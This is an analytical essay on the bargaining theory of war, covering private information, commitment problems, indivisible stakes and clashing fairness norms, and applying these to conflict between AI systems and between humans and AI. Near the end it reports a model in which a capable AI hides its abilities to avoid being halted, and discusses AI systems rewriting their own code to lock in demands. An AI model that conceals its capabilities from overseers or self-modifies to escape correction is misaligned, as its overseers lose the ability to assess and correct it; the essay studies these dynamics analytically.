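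Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If p is A's chance of winning and cA and cB are the costs of fighting, it runs from p − cA to p + cB. Its width is the total cost of war, here 0.30, so the range exists even when one side is much stronger. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.8, the range would run from 0.65 to 0.95 and be just as wide.

Fearon uses this result to reject some familiar explanations of war, such as the lack of a world government to prevent it, or each side's expectation that it will gain more than it loses. These may explain why a state would consider fighting, but not why two states would pass up every deal that both prefer to a fight.

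The result needs three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that A would win, even if the parties' estimates of it differ. Second, neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake. Third, the parties can divide the stake finely enough for some division to fall inside the range.

### Private information

Now suppose B's cost of fighting is either 0.05 or 0.30, with equal probability, and only B knows which. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights. B will accept a demand of up to 0.65 if its cost is 0.05, and up to 0.90 if its cost is 0.30.

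A can play safe by demanding 0.65, which B accepts in either case. Or it can demand 0.90. Half the time B accepts, and half the time B fights and A expects 0.45, so the average is

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.675

This is slightly more than 0.65, so A makes the risky demand and war breaks out half the time. In a war, A expects 0.45 and B 0.35, although any division giving A between 0.45 and 0.65 would have been better for both. A's gamble was reasonable given its beliefs, and it would have made the safe demand if the chance that B's cost was high had been below 44%.

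B can't credibly tell A its cost, because it gains by understating it. If A believed whatever it heard, a B with a cost of 0.30 would say 0.05. A would then demand 0.65 instead of 0.90, and B would keep 0.35 instead of 0.10. Since B would say 0.05 whether its cost was 0.05 or 0.30, A learns nothing from the announcement. Fearon therefore attributes the breakdown to the combination of a secret and an incentive to lie about it. A signal can help if it is too costly for a less determined state to send, but the obvious examples, such as mobilising troops, can themselves bring war closer.

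Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914. The Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined it.

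One way to test for this cause is to make B's cost public. A then demands the most B will accept, which is exactly 0.65 or 0.90 depending on B's cost, and nobody fights.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, doubts that private information explains every war. After a few years of civil war, the fighters usually know each other's tactics and resolve quite well, but they often keep fighting. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s. On Powell's reading, it went to war after it became more certain of them, because it had learned that he wanted more than it was willing to give. In the standard model of private information, learning more about the opponent should lead to a deal.

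### Optimism without secrets

The parties may also disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.6, B puts its own at 0.75, and war would cost each side 0.15. A will not accept less than 0.45 and B will not accept less than 0.60. These minimums add up to 1.05, which is more than the whole stake of 1, so no division satisfies both. The bargaining range disappears whenever the sum of the two estimates exceeds 1 by more than the total cost of war, and here it exceeds 1 by 0.35 while war costs 0.30.

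Fearon holds that fully rational parties can disagree like this only if they have different information. He relies on an argument by the game theorist John Harsanyi that rational agents with the same evidence should assign the same probabilities. On this view, military analysts who study the same facts and reach different conclusions are reasoning imperfectly. If so, sharing information should resolve disagreements between fully rational parties.

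Not all economists accept Harsanyi's argument. In *Bargaining without a Common Prior*, Yildiz (2003) studies players who know each other's beliefs, have no private information, and still disagree. In one example, two players must divide a dollar that is worth 1 today, a fraction δ of that tomorrow, and nothing afterwards. Each is certain of making tomorrow's offer. Because the dollar is worthless after tomorrow, whoever makes that offer can keep all of it. If δ is 0.6, each player wants at least 0.6 today, which is more than half the dollar, so they cannot agree.

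The problem can disappear if the optimism lasts longer. Suppose the dollar lasts four days, losing 40% of its value each day, and each player is always certain of making every remaining offer. On the third day they fail to agree, for the same reason as before. On the second day, both know that a refusal means waiting until the fourth, when the dollar will be worth only 0.36 of its current value. The player who makes the second day's offer must therefore give the other 0.36 and can keep only 0.64. On the first day, the prospect of getting 0.64 tomorrow is worth 0.384. Both players expect to be the one who gets it, but they agree immediately because two shares of 0.384 add up to only 0.768, which is less than the full dollar available that day.

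Yildiz proves a general version of this result and concludes that, in this kind of bargaining, persistent optimism alone does not cause delay. A later review, *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2011), explains that optimists do wait when a deadline is near or when each expects coming events to change the other's mind.

This offers little reassurance about war. The players in the example are optimistic about their share of a future agreement, but fighting is an outside option, and Yildiz notes that people who are optimistic about an outside option may hold out for it however stubborn the other side is.

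When two parties disagree about who would win a war but have no private information, disclosure cannot help, but they can bet on a simulated war instead. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, imagines two countries with access to a war simulator that they both trust. Suppose A and B let one run of the simulator decide who gets the whole stake, and the loser has to honour the result. A thinks it will win with probability 0.6, which is better than the 0.45 it expects from fighting. B thinks it will win with probability 0.75, which is better than the 0.60 it expects from fighting. Both prefer the simulation, even though they still disagree about the odds. This works because they disagree about a fact and can accept the same way of settling it.

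### Commitment problems

Bargaining can fail even when both sides have full information, because one of them will later want to break the deal. Suppose the territory now yields 1 in each of five periods, and whoever wins a war keeps all the income from then on. Fighting still costs each side 0.15, paid once. Both sides know that A's chance of winning is 0.6 in the first period and 0.3 afterwards.

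If A fights immediately, it expects 5 × 0.6 − 0.15 = 2.85. To avoid a fight, B can hand over all of the first period's income, which is 1. But from the second period on, B could fight and expect 4 × 0.7 − 0.15 = 2.65, so it won't accept less than that. This leaves A with at most 4 − 2.65 = 1.35. B can therefore credibly offer A at most 1 + 1.35 = 2.35 for peace, and A attacks because it expects 2.85 from fighting.

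A 60–40 split in every period would give A 3 and B 2, while war in the first period gives them 2.85 and 1.85. B would accept this deal in the first period, but in the second it would get only 1.6 from keeping to it, against 2.65 from fighting. A can foresee that B would break the deal. As Fearon puts it, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, not because it expects to be attacked.

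Powell's general condition for this kind of breakdown is that the rising side's payoff from fighting grows by more than the parties would save by avoiding a war. The danger therefore comes from large, rapid shifts in power. In the example, B's payoff from fighting grows from 1.85 to 2.65, an increase of 0.80, while peace saves only 0.30. If A's chance of winning fell no lower than 0.425, the increase would be at most 0.30 and the two could stay at peace.

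An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem, even if power is not about to shift. In the one-period dispute, suppose A would win with probability 0.8 if it attacked first and 0.4 if B did. A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65, and B will keep it only if A gets no more than 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, so no division satisfies both. Fearon compares the parties to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. He doubts that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to cause a war by itself, and thinks it more often makes other problems harder to solve by narrowing the range of divisions both sides would accept.

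A concession can also shift power directly. If two countries bargain over a hill that commands the surrounding land, whoever gets the hill will be stronger in the next round and can demand more. Powell gives the Golan Heights in 1967 as an example, and his condition covers such concessions too.

Making contracts enforceable tests for a commitment problem. If a court could hold B to a 60–40 split for all five periods, A would have no reason to attack. The same court could prevent a surprise attack by punishing whoever struck first. Without such a court, the rising side may be able to protect itself by giving up some of its new strength, and in Fearon's model it sometimes has reason to do so.

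### Indivisible stakes

Suppose instead that A and B dispute something that only one of them can have, such as a throne. Whoever doesn't get it is left with nothing, which is worse than fighting, from which A expects 0.45 and B expects 0.25. Both would still prefer a range of possible divisions to war, but the throne can't be divided.

Fearon accepts that indivisible stakes can cause war but doubts that they explain many wars. Most disputes involve several issues, so a side that loses on one can win on another or take money. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid a war with Spain. Parties can also take turns or draw lots, as some Mafia families have done with construction contracts.

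Powell argues that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. War is already a lottery for the stake, but fighting it leaves both sides worse off. A and B could hold a lottery with the same odds and no fighting, which would give them expected payoffs of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.45 and 0.25. Any lottery that gives A a chance between 0.45 and 0.75 is better for both than war. But the loser of the draw gets nothing, and could expect 0.45 (if it is A) or 0.25 (if it is B) by fighting after all. Powell compares this with arbitration, which is cheaper than going to court but pointless if the losing party can ignore the ruling. The parties therefore face a commitment problem, because they have no way to bind the loser to the result.

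This is correct but incomplete. If A and B could divide the stake, they would not need anyone to enforce the division, because a 60–40 split gives each of them more than fighting would. They rely on a lottery only because the stake is all or nothing, and the loser will want to break the promise to accept the result. Making the stake divisible or enforcing the lottery would therefore end the breakdown, so one can reasonably call either indivisibility or the lack of enforcement the cause.

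### Stakes that become indivisible

People fight over Jerusalem, Kashmir and Northern Ireland as though the land could not be divided, although physically it easily could be. Stacie Goddard argues in *Uncommon Ground* (2006) that whether territory becomes indivisible depends on how the parties justify their claims. Leaders choose justifications that will win them support, and these appeal to some groups and not others. Some justifications build ties between the two camps, so that each can recognise the other's claim as legitimate, while others lock leaders into positions that prevent this recognition. Leaders who are locked in bring incompatible claims to the negotiations, and the territory becomes indivisible without anyone intending it. Goddard applies the argument to Ulster and concludes that its indivisibility was avoidable.

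Powell summarises work by Ron Hassner, who holds that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and that they come to see other territory that way as a dispute goes on. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* replies to both Goddard and Hassner with a more hopeful view, based on research into how people come to regard land as sacred.

Powell argues that indivisible stakes do not explain war, because a lottery would still be better than fighting. This argument holds only if the parties care who gets the territory but not how it is allocated. A movement that regards the land as rightfully its own may refuse a lottery, since taking part would concede that the other side could have a valid claim. Fearon comes close to this point when he discusses the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War, in which norms made the throne indivisible. The two candidates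 could in principle have taken turns, but he remarks that alternating kings would have violated too many conventions and norms.

Goddard's cases are the hardest to distinguish from a clash of fairness norms. In an ordinary clash, each side would accept some division, such as 60–40 or 50–50, and so admits that the other is owed something. In Goddard's cases, each side may claim everything. But a principle that awards its holder the whole stake is still a principle, and two such principles produce demands that total 200% of the stake instead of 110%, so the difference may only be one of degree.

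On Goddard's account, a deal becomes possible when the parties justify their claims in terms that the other side can recognise, even if the land itself stays as it is. Because that remedy works on the norms, cases like Ulster seem closer to a clash of norms than to a dispute over an indivisible object. However, Goddard's leaders choose their justifications for political advantage and are then trapped by them, whereas an agent with a fairness norm may have held it all along.

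### The same tests on a clash of principles

In the earlier one-period dispute, the stake is divisible, A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, and war costs each side 0.15. A believes the parties should share in proportion to their power, so it insists on 0.6. B believes they should share equally, so it insists on 0.5. The demands add up to 1.1, which is more than the whole stake. If neither gives way, they fight, and A expects 0.45 and B expects 0.25. A's proposal would have given them 0.6 and 0.4, and B's would have given them 0.5 each, so both sides would have done better under either proposal than by fighting.

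*Disclosure.* A and B already know the odds, the costs and each other's principles, but they may not know how firmly the other insists on its principle. Suppose A learns for certain that B would rather fight than take less than 0.5. If A cared only about its own share, it would now accept 0.5, because that is more than the 0.45 it expects from fighting. If A treats its principle as binding, it will refuse, and disclosure will only have shown each side that the other will not move. This resembles Powell's account of Britain in 1939, where learning more made war more likely.

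Disclosure might also reveal that B was bluffing and would accept 0.4. The parties would then reach a deal, and the cause of the breakdown would have been private information about resolve. So appeals to principles by both sides before a breakdown do not prove that the principles caused it, because both sides must also have meant what they said.

A court can enforce a contract for a 60–40 or a 50–50 split, but someone must first choose which. The parties in this example do not need a court, because either split gives each side more than it could get by attacking.

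A lottery has no obvious use here, because the stake is already divisible. If A and B flipped a fair coin to choose between their proposals, A would get 0.55 on average and B 0.45, so each would get 0.05 less than it considers fair. Changing the odds would not satisfy both, because each party can expect the share it wants (0.6 for A, 0.5 for B) only if the lottery always picks its own proposal. A lottery for the whole stake would move the dispute from shares to odds, because A would want a 60% chance of winning and B would want 50%.

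Powell avoids this question by setting the lottery's odds equal to the odds of war. His proof needs only a lottery that both sides prefer to fighting, and the odds of war are convenient because they always provide one. But they are not neutral between A and B. Giving A a 60% chance because it would win 60% of wars applies A's principle of sharing by power, which B has already rejected. A coin toss between the two proposals would work if both parties cared more about an even-handed procedure than about expected shares, but then they would already agree on a principle about procedures.

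The table shows how each breakdown responds when one thing changes and the rest stays the same.

| What stands in the way | Disclose everything | Make contracts enforceable | Make the stake divisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's cost of fighting is secret | Deal | War still possible | War still possible |
| Each side overrates its chances | War | Deal, if both trust a cheap test | War |
| A's power is about to fall | War | Deal | War |
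| The stake is all or nothing | War | Deal, by lottery | Deal |
| A insists on 60–40, B on 50–50 | War | War | War |

The second and last rows are the easiest to confuse, because both describe open disagreements that remain after disclosure. Optimists can bet on a simulation because each expects it to come out in its favour. A and B already agree about what a simulation would show, so they have no forecast to bet on. They disagree because B does not think that military strength should decide who gets what.

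The clash differs from the other wars because the usual remedies fail to end it. A shared principle would end it, as it did on the cluster, but this is weaker evidence that the clash is distinct, because a shared norm would have prevented some of the other wars too. If both parties felt bound to an equal split, A would not gamble on demanding 0.90, and B would accept half the stake whether its cost of fighting was high or low. If B felt bound to honour a 60–40 split for five periods, A could trust it without a court.

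The tests can also miss a cause when two are present at once. Suppose A and B hold these principles and B's cost of fighting is also secret. Revealing the cost would not produce a deal, and neither would a shared belief in splitting the gains from peace equally, since B could still lie about its cost to get a larger share. Neither result would show that the factor removed was harmless, because A and B would agree only if both factors were removed.

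### The three causes in writing on AI conflict

Clifton's agenda on preventing destructive conflict between advanced AI systems starts from Fearon's list of explanations. Following Powell, it sets indivisibility aside because a draw from the simulator could decide who gets the stake. That leaves credibility and incomplete information as the most plausible explanations.

General progress in AI capabilities may not solve the problem of private information. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that agents keep secrets because they benefit from it, not because they are unable to communicate.

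Most of this literature is about conflicts between humans and AI systems, or between states competing over AI. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that information failures and commitment problems would both be unusually severe between humans and AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. A benchmark score does not translate into a chance of winning a war, there are no earlier wars between humans and AI systems to learn from, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same data. AI capabilities may also grow quickly and in jumps, which is the dangerous pattern under Powell's condition. Even the obvious compromises could shift power. For example, an AI system that agrees to have an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation.

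*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) formalizes two of these concerns. In its model, humans can halt the transition to a more powerful AI, much as a declining state can start a preventive war. They sometimes do so even though continuing could have left both sides better off. These wasteful halts disappear if the AI can bind itself in advance to a later division, so they meet the test for a commitment problem. The paper also shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and such systems are not too common, a capable AI will hide its abilities whenever hiding them is easy enough. This holds whether or not the AI shares human goals, so concealment is not evidence of bad intentions.

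Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure rivals who fear that it will use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their distinction between two remedies closely matches the tests. If learning what the United States really intends would be enough to reassure rivals, the problem is purely one of information. If the United States would be tempted to break its word once it had the advantage, it has to change its own incentives or remove its ability to attack. They add that intentions change, which Fearon's model leaves out. Even a truthful statement of what today's leaders want is little evidence of what their successors will want, or what the same leaders will want once they have overwhelming power.

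All of these models omit the parties' ideas of fairness. Mohseni, for instance, assumes that humans and the AI divide resources by a weighted Nash solution whenever a deal is possible. This simplification is reasonable for studying power, but it assumes that both sides accept the same rule for dividing resources, which is what A and B disagree about.

Goldstein's third cause of war is more relevant to that question. Wars often stay limited because both sides recognise the same stopping places, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians. Humans and AI systems may have few of these in common, since an AI system may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return. Goldstein models this as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3.

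Goldstein classes this as a commitment problem, but the payoffs do not fit that label. If each side expects the other to hold back, it does better by holding back too (0.4 rather than 0.3), so neither would want to break an agreement and no enforcement is needed. Their problem is coordinating their expectations. Fearon discusses a game of this type and thinks two states could easily solve it by talking. That seems right when, as here, one outcome is best for both, but it is much less clear when several outcomes are acceptable and each side has a principled reason to prefer a different one.

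Powell reports in a footnote that Fearon later suggested coordination problems as another way to explain war, with fighting as one of several possible equilibria. Powell considers this explanation weak unless someone can say why the parties would end up in an equilibrium that is worse for both. Incompatible fairness norms could be such a reason, since they lead each party to seek a different agreement. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni's 2022 taxonomy of conflict between AI systems also considers causes beyond Fearon's list.

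## Commitment races and hard bargaining for advantage

Two bargainers with no views about fairness can still make incompatible demands. Each may commit to a large demand, hoping the other will give way, and learn too late that the other has done the same. Bargaining then fails because the parties can bind themselves before they reach a deal, whereas in Fearon's commitment problems it fails because they cannot bind themselves to keep one.

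### How binding oneself can pay

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. If the buyer announces that he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him, because the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. Schelling suggests that the buyer can make the announcement true by making an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so he will refuse it. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept, so the buyer gains by making some of his own options worse.

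This works only if the seller can see the bet and cannot undo it. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The third party might well agree, since it gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The bet therefore binds the buyer only as long as the seller cannot easily reach the third party.

Schelling also imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer irrevocable. Whoever makes a firm offer first wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. But if they bargain by letter, and each offer becomes binding when signed, both may sign before either letter arrives. If the buyer has offered $16,000 and the seller has asked for $19,000, neither can move and there is no sale, even though each had a good reason to sign early. A bargainer who is known to be unreachable by mail can even have an advantage, because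 nobody can deter them by committing first.

### Two AI systems that each lock in 60%

AI systems could end up like the two letter writers. Suppose two systems contest a resource, and each can hand the negotiation to a successor that it has permanently programmed to demand 60%. Each can verify what the other has done, but only after a delay. If one system locks in the demand and the other stays flexible, the flexible one settles for 40%. They split the resource equally if neither locks in the demand, and both get nothing if both do.

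| | B locks in 60% | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A locks in 60% | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| A stays flexible | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but the worst outcome for both is that neither does. A driver who visibly cannot swerve wins, because the other then has to swerve to avoid a crash.

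If p is the probability that B has locked, A expects 60(1 − p) from locking and 40p + 50(1 − p) from staying flexible, so locking is better whenever p is below 0.2. In the symmetric equilibrium, each system locks with probability 0.2, so they clash 4% of the time and expect 48 each. The loss is small because 60% is a moderate demand. If the successors demanded 90%, locking would be better for any p below 0.8. In the symmetric equilibrium, they would then clash 64% of the time and expect 18 each.

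Neither system needs to think that 60% is fair. If each could see the other's commitment immediately, the slower one would accept 40% and they would not clash. An agent that sincerely believes in equal division might still refuse 40%.

### Commitments that may fail

People who commit themselves can often back down, unlike a permanently programmed successor. A union leader who vows never to accept less than $2 an hour may later find that the members would forgive a lower settlement. In 1982, the economist Vincent Crawford built this uncertainty into a formal model of Schelling's argument. Two bargainers announce demands simultaneously. If the demands are incompatible, each bargainer privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer.

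*Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reproduces Crawford's main result in a slightly simpler version. Backing down costs each bargainer more than the whole stake with probability q, and nothing otherwise. If both back down, each gets what the other offered plus half of what remains.

Suppose q is 0.2 and B demands half. If A also demands half, it gets 0.5 for certain. If A demands 0.6 instead, there are four possibilities:

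- A cannot back down but B can, so A gets 0.6. This has probability 0.16.
- A can back down but B cannot, so A accepts B's offer of 0.5. This also has probability 0.16.
- Both can back down and do, so A gets 0.55. This has probability 0.64.
- Neither can back down, and both get nothing. This has probability 0.04.

A expects 0.528, so the bigger demand is worth the risk. Dutta shows that when q is below one half, every equilibrium has some chance of impasse. For any q, there is also an equilibrium in which both sides demand (1 + q)/2 and reach an impasse with probability q². With q at 0.2, both demand 0.6 and fail 4% of the time, as in the game with the two successors. With q at 0.9, both demand 0.95 and fail 81% of the time. However, more cautious equilibria usually exist when commitments are this likely to hold.

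Dutta's revised version gives an example from Indian politics. The campaigner Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible public demands about an anti-corruption bill before either knew how the public would respond. Hazare attracted unprecedented support and would have lost credibility by retreating. The government had less to lose, so it backed down. If the public had punished the government as severely for retreating as it would have punished Hazare, both might have held firm.

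The result depends on how the cost of backing down varies. Dutta also considers a case in which the cost can take any value within a range and is the same for both sides, who learn it almost exactly after making their demands. In that case, impasse cannot occur in equilibrium. A bigger demand leaves the opponent less to gain from backing down, so the opponent is more likely to hold firm, which discourages big demands. An AI system with a fixed instruction seems closer to Crawford's all-or-nothing case, since no moderate incentive would get it to back down.

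### Imitating stubborn bargainers

Bargainers who have no way to commit to a demand can also hold out if a few others are stubborn by nature. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models a stubborn bargainer as one who always demands a fixed share, accepts that share or more, and rejects anything less. Ordinary bargainers care only about what they get and when, but they can pretend to be stubborn.

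Suppose each side has a 1% chance of being a stubborn type that always demands 0.6 of the total, and each day of delay reduces both sides' payoffs by 5%. Both open by demanding 0.6. An ordinary bargainer can concede and get 0.4 immediately, or wait in the hope that the other concedes first. It loses 0.02 (5% of 0.4) by waiting a day, and gains an extra 0.2 if the other concedes, so waiting is worthwhile only if the other concedes at a rate of at least 10% a day. In equilibrium, ordinary bargainers concede just often enough to make each side's rate exactly 10%. As time passes without a concession, each side becomes more confident that the other is stubborn. After about 46 days, every ordinary bargainer has conceded.

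Permanent breakdown requires both sides to be stubborn, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. But delay consumes at least a fifth of the stake on average, because an ordinary bargainer expects only 0.4, which is what it would get by conceding immediately. Making stubbornness rarer does not reduce this loss if 0.6 is the only demand available to imitate. Abreu and Gul find that the loss vanishes as stubbornness becomes rarer if there are also stubborn types with more moderate demands, including some who ask for just under half. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested a version of the model in the laboratory in *Bargaining and reputation* and found that people imitated the stubborn types that the experimenters had introduced.

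Abreu and Gul call their stubborn types irrational, but someone with a firm fairness norm could behave in much the same way. If a few people sincerely believed they were owed 60%, everyone else would therefore have a reason to claim the same belief.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that advanced AI systems may have strong reasons to commit too early. The argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how the situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat, even an outrageous one, and threatens others when it expects them to give in. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the other does. An agent counts as second if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of clock time.

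Each agent is therefore under pressure to commit before it has learned or thought much, although both would do better if both waited. Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent system that sees the danger may not escape it, because working out a wiser commitment takes time, during which the other agent could commit first. A system might bind itself while it is still less sensible than it will later become.

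Threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society. But an AI system could make a lifelong commitment by changing its own code, and it might have less reason than a person to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, and hopes that a system foolish enough to join one would be too foolish in other respects to do much harm.

In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems separately resolve to punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash division as bullying, and the other regards any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky division as bullying. They meet many years later and end up in all-out war. If this happened on the cluster, with A holding the Nash principle and B the Kalai-Smorodinsky one, A would demand 66.7 units and B would demand 38.2. Each would see the other as a bully, though the two divisions differ by 4.9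 units. The race explains why the systems committed early and firmly, but the clash also required them to hold different principles, each favouring its holder.

### Why conditional commitments may not help

More capable agents might bind themselves to conditional policies instead of fixed demands. For example, an agent could commit to asking for 60%, but to taking what is left if the other agent has already locked in a demand. DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo “equilibrium”* why such agents may still clash, even though conditional policies seem to let them always avoid it.

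In DiGiovanni's setting, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each commit to a program that bargains for them and can respond to information about the other program. All commitments are credible, and private information is not an obstacle. Bob could avoid conflict by first looking at Alice's program, perhaps on a trusted server where she has registered it, and then choosing a compatible demand.

Alice can anticipate this. If Bob looks before committing, he probably plans to adapt, and she can get more from someone who adapts, so she has a reason to include a clause that demands more if Bob has looked. Even if she cannot write such a clause, she can watch the server and lock in a high demand as soon as he accesses it.

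Suppose the clause would demand 60%. Bob gets 40% for certain if he looks. He can instead commit to demanding half without looking, which gets him 50% if Alice's program turns out to be compatible and nothing if it doesn't. He does better not to look if he thinks the chance of a clash is below 20%. If the clause would demand 80%, that threshold rises to 60%. The more Alice would take from Bob if he adapts, the greater the risk of a clash he will accept to avoid adapting.

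Bob could instead choose his program without looking, but have it lower its demand if the two demands are incompatible. But Alice has a reason to demand more from any such program, so Bob might prefer one that stands firm. Alice faces the same choice, so both may commit to firm, incompatible demands.

The remaining possibility is that Alice and Bob reason so similarly that each can treat their own choice as deciding the other's, or at least as strong evidence of it. Bob could then choose a moderate demand and expect Alice to do the same. DiGiovanni thinks agents can't count on being this similar. Two agents may accept the same theory of rational choice and still model the situation differently, notice different evidence, or take different shortcuts in their calculations.

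DiGiovanni concludes only that conditional commitments do not guarantee compatible demands, not that conflict is inevitable or that risking it is always rational. The argument assumes that Alice can tell when Bob is adapting. If he could look without leaving a trace, and his program did not reveal that it would give way, she could not single him out.

Standard game theory would avoid much of this by assuming that the agents play an equilibrium, in which each chooses the best strategy against what the other actually does. But Alice and Bob both have reasons not to find out what the other will do before they commit. They might try to predict each other from past behaviour, but Bob may have made his earlier choices when less was at stake, and may since have changed his mind about how others reason. Alice can predict him by introspection only if he reasons as she does, and DiGiovanni expects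 there to be several groups of rational agents who can predict members of their own group but not outsiders. If so, a breakdown between Alice and Bob would be miscoordination, because each would have committed on an uncertain guess about the other.

### "Unfair" is not yet an explanation

The argument about Alice and Bob doesn't refer to fairness. DiGiovanni deliberately avoids saying that "Bob doesn't want to be exploited" or that Bob would want to punish Alice for an unfair demand. These heuristics may well be right, but they don't explain Bob's behaviour without an account of why he would reason this way.

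Loose descriptions can also lead to wrong predictions. One can describe Bob as wanting to move first, but DiGiovanni is not convinced that he would therefore ignore every offer of a safe Pareto improvement, because the description does not show why learning about such an offer would harm him. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies.

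The same criticism applies to the claim that talks failed because B thought A's demand was unfair. B might refuse an unfair deal on principle, either because it cares about fairness itself, as people do in Birkeland and Tungodden's model, or because its training gave it a fixed rule. But B might also refuse because it expects a better offer, in which case its talk of fairness is part of a strategy.

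### Telling principled insistence from strategy

The size of a demand is weak evidence of the motive behind it. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), two purely self-interested players repeatedly make demands, and a player who backs down incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the concession. When the penalties become extremely large, players who always settle without delay divide the gains in a fixed ratio that depends on their patience and their penalties. If these are the same for both players, their gains are equal, so on the cluster they would choose the egalitarian split. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur finds that players whose commitments rarely hold end up close to a weighted Nash solution. An observer who sees B ask for exactly 45.8 or 33.3 units therefore cannot conclude that B holds a principle.

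A more informative test is to change the situation and see how the demand changes. The first change is to swap the agents' roles. The table shows how many units of the cluster different agents would demand in each role.

| Agent | In A's position | In B's position |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere egalitarian | 54.2 | 45.8 |
| Opportunist who cites whichever principle pays best | 84 | 45.8 |
| Dutta's strategist, with equal patience and costs | 54.2 | 45.8 |

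Swapping the agents' positions exposes an opportunist, who favours the egalitarian norm in B's position and the utilitarian norm in A's. People also often favour the norm that suits them. In *Behavioural Economics*, Crawford (2013) reviews bargaining experiments in which players with a larger prize usually kept it secret when they could, so an equal split of the lottery tickets was the only norm both sides could apply.

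The strategist passes the role-reversal test because its demand, like the egalitarian's, follows from the bargaining situation. Distinguishing the two requires changing something that affects bargaining strength but not the egalitarian principle. If A's cost of backing down doubled, Dutta's model would eventually give A twice B's gain, and a strategist in B's position would get only 23.1 units, while a sincere egalitarian would still ask for 45.8.

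A similar test is to change who moves first or how readily the counterpart gives way. If Alice and Bob are both strategic, Alice demands more when Bob adapts, and Bob takes the remaining 40% when he sees that she has already locked in 60%. An agent with a fairness norm should ask for the same share regardless of these changes. The test has to come before the agent commits, because a strategist that has already committed cannot change its demand either.

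Another way to test whether an agent is principled or strategic is to offer it more than its principle allots. A fairness norm binds both parties, so if A holds the Nash principle and B offers it 75 units, A should return 8.3 of them, whereas a strategist would keep all 75. Returning the excess is good evidence of principle, unless the agent is trying to build a reputation. Keeping it is much weaker evidence of strategy, because many people care about both fairness and themselves. In Birkeland and Tungodden's model, someone with a weight of 8 on fairness who considers 0.667 of the stake fair would most like to have 0.729, and would accept the whole stake rather than no deal.

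Another test is how an agent behaves in secret. Schelling stresses that binding oneself is pointless unless the other side knows about it, and that staking one's reputation on a demand requires an audience. Suppose an agent that has not bound itself receives a final offer from a counterpart it will never meet again, and nobody else will learn what happened. Refusing would gain it nothing, so if it understands the situation and still refuses, it probably cares about the principle.

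### Hard cases

These tests can give different results at different times if an agent adopts a norm because the norm benefits it. Suppose an AI system expects to bargain from B's position, calculates that the egalitarian principle would give it the most, and rewrites itself to hold that principle sincerely. It then asks for only 54.2 units in A's position, returns anything extra, and rejects a final offer of 40 units in B's position even if it could accept in secret. Its opportunism is visible only before the rewrite, when it would have chosen the utilitarian principle if it had expected A's position. The system chose the norm strategically but now insists on it out of principle. Learning that its counterpart had committed to an incompatible principle could have changed the system's mind before the rewrite, but not afterwards.

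A sincere norm can also work as a commitment without anyone intending it to. Schelling remarks that a sophisticated negotiator may struggle to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man, so a well-known egalitarian might get offers that a strategist could not. This benefit does not make the egalitarian's insistence strategic. It is strategic if the egalitarian would drop it once it stopped helping, for example when A has irrevocably locked in 66.7 units and B must choose between 33.3 and nothing. Sincerity is also not always an advantage. In the symmetric example based on Abreu and Gul, stubborn bargainers do slightly worse than ordinary ones, who can imitate them and give up in time.

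An AI system may sincerely insist on a norm that its developer chose for gain. One then has to apply the tests to the developer, by asking whether it would have chosen the same norm for a system bargaining from the other position. A developer that serves both buyers and sellers has little to gain from a norm that favours buyers, while a company that trains a system only to buy on its own behalf has more to gain. A developer also gives grounds for suspicion if it advertises that the system never compromises and then makes itself unavailable during talks. A developer that can still change the system's instructions is more like the third party to the house buyer's bet, because the other side can try to negotiate with it directly.

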